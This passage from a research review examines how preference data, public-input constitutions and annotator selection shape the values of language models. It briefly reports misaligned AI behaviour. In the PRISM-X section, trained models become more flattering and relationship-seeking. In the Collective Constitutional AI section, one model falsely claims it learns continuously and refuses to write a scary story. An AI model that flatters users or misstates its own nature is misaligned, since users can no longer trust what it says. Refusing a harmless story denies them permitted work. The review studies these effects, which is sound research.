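The researchers then tested whether models could learn more from such sets. They took about 6,000 opening messages from PRISM and gathered candidate answers in three ways. For each message, GPT-4o chose the answer that best expressed a given value, such as tradition. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare them with the originals. A win rate of 50 percent means no change. The table shows results for the smaller model after instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation.

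| Value favoured in training | Four separate Llama answers | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Four Llama answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Four contrasting answers from one model were much better for learning the values than answers from 21 models. That comparison isn't quite fair, since PRISM's models were older and were told to keep answers to 50 words. Comparing the first and last columns is fairer because the same model wrote both sets of answers.

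Zhang and colleagues describe the overall change as a rise from near chance to about 70 to 90 percent. Across both models and all the fine-tuning methods, results with contrasting answers ranged from 55 to 96 percent. The lowest results were for secular-rational values, which the models already expressed by default. Giving a model ten examples in the prompt, with no further training, worked less reliably. With this method, the smaller model scored 43 percent for survival values with contrasting answers, compared with 49 percent with PRISM's original answers.

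GPT-4o was the judge that both picked the preferred answers and marked the results. This overlap matters less because the question was whether a model could learn the judge's preference, whatever it was. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, the judge matched the labels 86 percent of the time for the traditional dimension and 78 percent for the survival one. But a judge told to favour tradition does so in every comparison, and few people are that consistent. The experiment shows that contrasting answers make such a preference learnable, but not that real annotators' choices contain one.

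Any model is also limited in the contrasting answers it can offer. When models play members of a group, they often give the group opinions it doesn't hold, as they did when simulating Koreans. A religious reader might find Llama's idea of a religious answer as foreign as the secular ones. Two broad dimensions also can't capture everything people disagree about, and Zhang and colleagues measured the remedy's benefits only on these two. They acknowledge that this makes their evidence for the remedy weaker than their evidence for the problem.

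### The data set and the people missing from it

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. Meta collected them through a data-labelling company in spring and autumn 2025, at $28 to $90 an hour. Annotators were instructed to rely only on their own opinions. They chose among three contrasting answers and one default answer at the start of each conversation, and among four contrasting answers in later turns.

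Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, while nearly all of PRISM's are in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where people disagree. Annotators explained their choice in 44 percent of the comparisons. Half of the annotators completed at least 26 conversations.

Unlike the 15,000 people surveyed, the annotators were not nationally representative. Meta tried only to match the people who use generative AI in each country, and did not succeed. It ran a second round of recruitment to reach groups missing from the first, then selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

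| Country | Annotators | Aged 55 or over | Same, balanced subset | No schooling beyond secondary | Same, balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 8% | 8% | 17% | 16% |
| France | 505 | 8% | 17% | 7% | 8% |
| India | 1,192 | 4% | 6% | 15% | 23% |
| Italy | 531 | 9% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| United States | 672 | 12% | 18% | 8% | 9% |

The project was well funded but still fell short on older people and people without degrees, often for practical reasons. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, so many finished late or not at all. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to write their explanations in English so that the company could check them. That probably excluded many people with less schooling in Brazil, France, India and Italy. Education was the hardest characteristic to balance, and Meta gave up trying. The paper breaks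 down the survey's results by country but not by age or education, so it can't show whether older people or people without degrees would choose differently.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that annotators marked only their favourite of the four answers, so nobody knows how they would have ranked the rest. Suppose 60 of 100 people would prefer any secular reply to a religious one, and 40 would prefer the religious one. They see three secular replies and one religious reply, and the 60 divide equally among the secular ones. The religious reply gets 40 votes and each secular reply gets 20. If a developer splits these choices into pairs, as preference training usually requires, the religious reply beats each secular one by two to one, although most people wanted a secular reply. A contrasting set can therefore exaggerate a minority view that an ordinary set can erase.

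Meta has a stake in this research. Its researchers argue that existing data sets are inadequate and offer the company's own as an improvement, and a Meta model wrote every answer in that data set. But the data are public, and other researchers have begun to train models on them.

### What models have learned from these preferences

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) compared their own data with Community Alignment. They used language models to turn answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, into example requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B for particular countries and tested it on 900 dilemmas, such as whether bonuses should be equal or based on merit. A language model scored the replies, and the researchers compared the scores with a survey of managers in each country.

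Training on Community Alignment brought the model moderately closer to India's scores but not to Brazil's. Training on PLURAL reduced the error for India by 28 percent. In a blind comparison, Indian evaluators considered the PLURAL model's replies more typical of their country's values 62 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for Brazilian evaluators, which is close to chance.

This test is hard for Community Alignment because it measures differences between countries, and Zhang and colleagues had found that preferences on everyday requests varied mainly within countries. Varied candidate answers don't guarantee varied models. Agarwal and colleagues found that after preference training on their own data, their models for different countries kept only about 18 percent of the variation between the countries' real scores, compared with 30 percent after instruction tuning on the same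 data.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned after two years and talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred a Llama model trained on all participants' pooled ratings to the standard version. Adapting the model to each person's own ratings added very little.

Training on the pooled ratings also made the models more flattering, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but the researchers worry about their long-term effects. The experiment didn't include a model trained on a narrower group's ratings, so the results don't show whether the variety of participants or simply the extra training made the difference.

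Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked directly for personal differences in both data sets. They gave each person $u$ a separate reward for an answer $y$ to a request $x$:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that an existing reward model produces for the answer, and $V$ holds a few directions in which tastes might vary. The weights $\bar{w}$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is how person $u$'s weights differ from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives everyone the same tastes.

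They fitted this to 200 of Community Alignment's English-language annotators, half of whom had supplied at least 225 pairs of answers. The shared taste correctly predicted about 67 percent of new choices, compared with 64 percent for the original reward model. Adding the personal terms made no detectable difference, and the result was similar on PRISM. When the researchers invented users with strong and sometimes opposite tastes, a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's, so the method can find clear differences when they exist.

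The annotators may still differ in ways the test can't detect. Their personal tastes may be weak or vary by topic. The original reward model may also have learned to ignore what they disagree about, in which case its numbers would contain too little information for $\delta_u$ to use. The test left out everyone who wrote in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, which excluded most of the comparisons that set Community Alignment apart from earlier data.

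## Collective Constitutional AI: asking the public for rules, and whether annotators should be representative

Community Alignment records which answers people prefer, and a model has to learn what those choices have in common. A company can also ask people directly what rules its model should follow. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say in how AI develops. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. In this version of Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans supplied the written principles instead of Anthropic's staff.

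### How votes became a constitution

A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match US adults on age, gender, income and geography. It didn't match on education, and its tools didn't allow matching by race. Participants also had to have recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted junk submissions. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would do little harm, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42 percent hadn't, and the filter required much more than having heard of it. Matching on age doesn't correct for this, because older people who talk about AI may want different things from older people who don't.

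Participants used an online tool called Polis to vote agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The researchers wrote the first 21 statements as examples of useful ones, and participants could add their own after 30 votes. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution couldn't meet, such as having the AI report crimes.

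Polis then sorted people into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. One had 708 members and the other 386. (These add up to more than 1,002, which the paper doesn't explain.) To choose among the statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. For a statement $s$, it multiplies together the estimated probability of agreement in each group $g$:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

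They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723. These invented votes show how the rule differs from a simple majority:

| Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 72% | 0.29 | No |
| 90% | 75% | 85% | 0.68 | No |
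| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

A statement passes only if at least 72 percent of each group agrees with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but this threshold is much harder to meet than an ordinary majority.

The score protects only the two groups that Polis found. Suppose people over 65 make up a tenth of each group, and all of them reject a rule that everyone else supports. The rule would still pass, with a score of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Huang and colleagues decided not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy, so their paper can't show whether this happened.

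The rule also keeps out anything people seriously disagree about. The rejected statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Participants mostly agreed on the rest, and the researchers suggest that public input could "transcend partisan divides". That is optimistic, because nearly everyone can agree that the AI should be fair and impartial and still disagree about what is fair in a given case. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

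The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished Public constitution had 75 principles. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution, which the paper calls the Standard constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

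### How the two models compared

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the pretraining text, the random seeds and the human feedback on helpfulness. That feedback came from paid annotators, so their preferences still shaped both models.

The two models were about equally capable. The Public model scored 72.3 percent on the MMLU exam questions and 85.6 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 72.4 and 85.2 percent for the Standard model. Raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. They rated the Standard model slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant.

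The Public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. These results are encouraging, but there was only one model of each kind, so another training run might give different gaps. A model that has learned to avoid unsupported claims would also do well on these questions, because the best answer is that there isn't enough information.

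On OpinionQA, the public's rules lowered the model's score for every political group by 2 to 3 percentage points, without moving it towards conservatives or liberals. The researchers think this is because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often, and OpinionQA counts refusals as unlike people's answers. A roughly representative sample had asked for an impartial model, and the model trained on their rules scored as less representative. People's own opinions on guns or abortion don't reliably show whether they want a chatbot to share them.

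The Public model answered factual questions more readily. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why it wasn't, while the Standard model said it had no view on "controversial claims". Some of the public's rules worked less well. One was to prefer answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously, while the Standard model correctly said that its responses didn't change with new experiences. Another rule was to choose the least scary response, and the Public model refused to write a scary story. The researchers picked prompts likely to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how common such responses are. They also didn't measure how closely either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tested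 whether such models follow particular principles.

### What companies and governments have done since

In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But Anthropic staff wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say the document states Anthropic's intentions for Claude, and they thank external reviewers for their contributions. The company has since sought advice from scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. These conversations may add religious views that ordinary preference data miss, but the participants are experts and leaders, not a sample of the public.

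OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger international exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and its rankings matched people's about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure partly depends on the ranking model, which had already been trained on human preferences. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

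OpenAI adopted some of the changes these rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected others after internal review. It didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether the company had understood their views. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

Both companies kept the final decision. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that a constitution as thorough as Anthropic's appears to settle questions that should stay open to public debate. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may limit how far the US government can regulate the contents of these documents. Campaigners have instead asked for public involvement at the international level. The Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies to become part of international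 AI governance, and Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. Their assembly would address how fast AI develops, but not what values a model should have.

### Three roles for an annotator

Whether annotators should resemble the public depends on what their judgements are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, which means designers should act on their decision because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree.

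| Labelling task | Role | Whom to recruit | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension | People who judge as the designers do | One label is usually enough |
| Is this medicine dose correct? | Evidence about facts | People who know about medicines | One label is usually enough |
| Is it offensive to repeat this word from a song? | Evidence about attitudes | A representative sample | Keep the percentages |
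| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Authority | A random, representative sample | Whatever procedure is fair |

A representative sample of annotators would be pointless for judging tone. Coyne argues that a company may choose its product's style, so it needs annotators who can copy its taste. OpenAI hired InstructGPT annotators who agreed with its researchers, which suits this purpose well.

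For the medicine dose, what annotators know matters more than how many there are. If three pharmacists are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97 percent of the time. To do about as well, a developer would need 101 members of the public who are each right 60 percent of the time. If a common misunderstanding means that each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of the 101 is right about 2 percent of the time, and hiring more people lowers that further.

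Variety among annotators can still help with questions of fact. A wheelchair user may notice dangerous travel advice that other annotators miss. Coyne points out that this calls for a diverse panel, which isn't the same as a proportional one. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population, a random panel of 20 has an 82 percent chance of including none of its members, so a developer who needs their knowledge has to recruit them deliberately.

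The song question is an opinion poll. Suppose the word offends 30 percent of people under 65 and 60 percent of people 65 or older, and the older group is a fifth of the population. The true figure is 36 percent, but a pool of annotators who are all under 65 would give 30 percent. A majority vote would record "not offensive" in both cases and hide the difference, which is why Coyne recommends keeping the percentages. It also makes no sense to check annotators here by how often they agree with one another, because the developer is trying to measure their disagreement.

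The election question has a factual answer, but whether a chatbot should give it or stay out of the matter is a decision about how the model should behave. Coyne argues that the public should have a say in that decision. Unlike a handful of freelancers, a random, representative group has some claim to decide for everyone, much as a legislature does.

The reasons for including older people therefore differ between the last two tasks. If their opinions matched everyone else's, leaving them out wouldn't distort an estimate of public attitudes, but they could still complain that others had decided for them. The weak link between demographics and labels in POPQUORN and later studies is a reason to doubt that quotas produce better evidence, but it doesn't affect the argument that people should have a say in such decisions.

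Companies often mix these roles. OpenAI also screened applicants for their knowledge of different cultural groups, which suggests that it wanted independent evidence as well. Coyne warns that a company could select annotators who agree with its staff, advertise them as independent experts or representatives of the public, and so appear to share responsibility for decisions it made itself.

### Jury learning: the developer names the jurors

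In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose that developers state openly whose labels count. Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a data set would label a new text. A developer then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, and the system draws matching annotators at random and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this 100 times and takes the median result.

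The choice of jurors can decide the outcome. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the system calls a comment toxic if the average rating is at least 1. Suppose a comment insults a group whose members would rate it 1.8, while everyone else would rate it 0.8. If that group has one seat on the jury, the average is 0.88 and the comment stays up, but with three seats the average is 1.05 and the system calls the comment toxic. Developers can also give a group extra seats only for comments that concern it.

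Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. Its predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier and 0.81 for a version given annotators' demographic groups but not their identities. Most of the improvement therefore came from modeling individuals, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments.

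The researchers then asked 18 moderators from online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-White people was 2.9 times as large in these juries as in the original data, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. On average, the juries reversed 13.6 percent of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments the annotators had disagreed about more. The researchers didn't compare these juries with one that had the same mix of people as the original data, so some of the reversals may come from the more accurate prediction method.

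All 18 moderators were 34 or younger. The form let them choose jurors by gender, race and politics, but not by age or education, although the data set recorded both. Naming the jurors makes such omissions visible but does not prevent them.

Coyne counts jury learning as an example of authority, but it is doubtful that it meets his own standard. He says that annotators' authority depends on random or representative selection and on designers staying at arm's length. In jury learning, the designer picks the mix of jurors and can keep changing it after seeing the verdicts. The jurors' votes are also predictions of how people would judge the case, and those people never discuss it. Gordon and colleagues make a more modest claim, that someone always chooses whose views a classifier follows and should do so openly. They accept that a developer could select racist jurors or use a jury to avoid blame,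 and they want companies to publish the jury's composition.

### Whether annotators should mirror the public

Supporters of proportional representation can point out that every other method gives somebody the power to choose who takes part. A company that recruits experts decides who is an expert, and one that gives extra seats to a minority decides which minority deserves them. A random sample leaves less room for such choices and also answers the complaint that a few designers impose their values on millions of users.

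But in a proportional sample, the majority can outvote the people a decision affects most. If a tenth of annotators belong to a group that a joke insults, the other nine-tenths decide whether it is acceptable. Majority rule is easier to accept when everyone wins some of the time, but a small group may lose on every question that matters to it. Group-aware consensus gives an opinion group something close to a veto, and jury learning can give a minority more seats. Both methods depart from one person, one vote, and a veto also protects groups whose views are hostile to others. In the 2023 experiment, a prejudiced opinion group could have blocked a rule against discrimination if more than 28 percent of its members opposed it.

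Nobody should vote on facts such as medicine doses or the moon landing, but this is a weaker objection to asking the public for rules, because the public may choose to defer to evidence. Participants in 2023 supported a principle that the model should favor facts over opinion, and the model trained on their rules was the one that answered the moon landing question.

Declining to take sides avoids picking a winner on a question such as abortion, and many participants seem to have wanted that. But someone still has to decide which questions are open, and the Standard model treated the moon landing as an open question. Declining can also disappoint the user in the previous section who wants a religious reply to a loss, since a reply that avoids religion is close to the secular one. For requests like that, a model could ask what the user wants, and no sample of the public would need to decide.

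Coyne proposes that developers stop collecting one overall judgement of which answer is better and instead use separate groups of annotators for style, accuracy, offensiveness and political controversy, each recruited for its role. That would cost more, and it leaves open how much each judgement should count when they conflict, as when an accurate answer is also offensive. Coyne suggests that designers, evidence or the public's representatives might settle this question too. None of them settled it in the 2023 experiment, where the constitution did not rank its 75 principles and left the trade-offs to the model.
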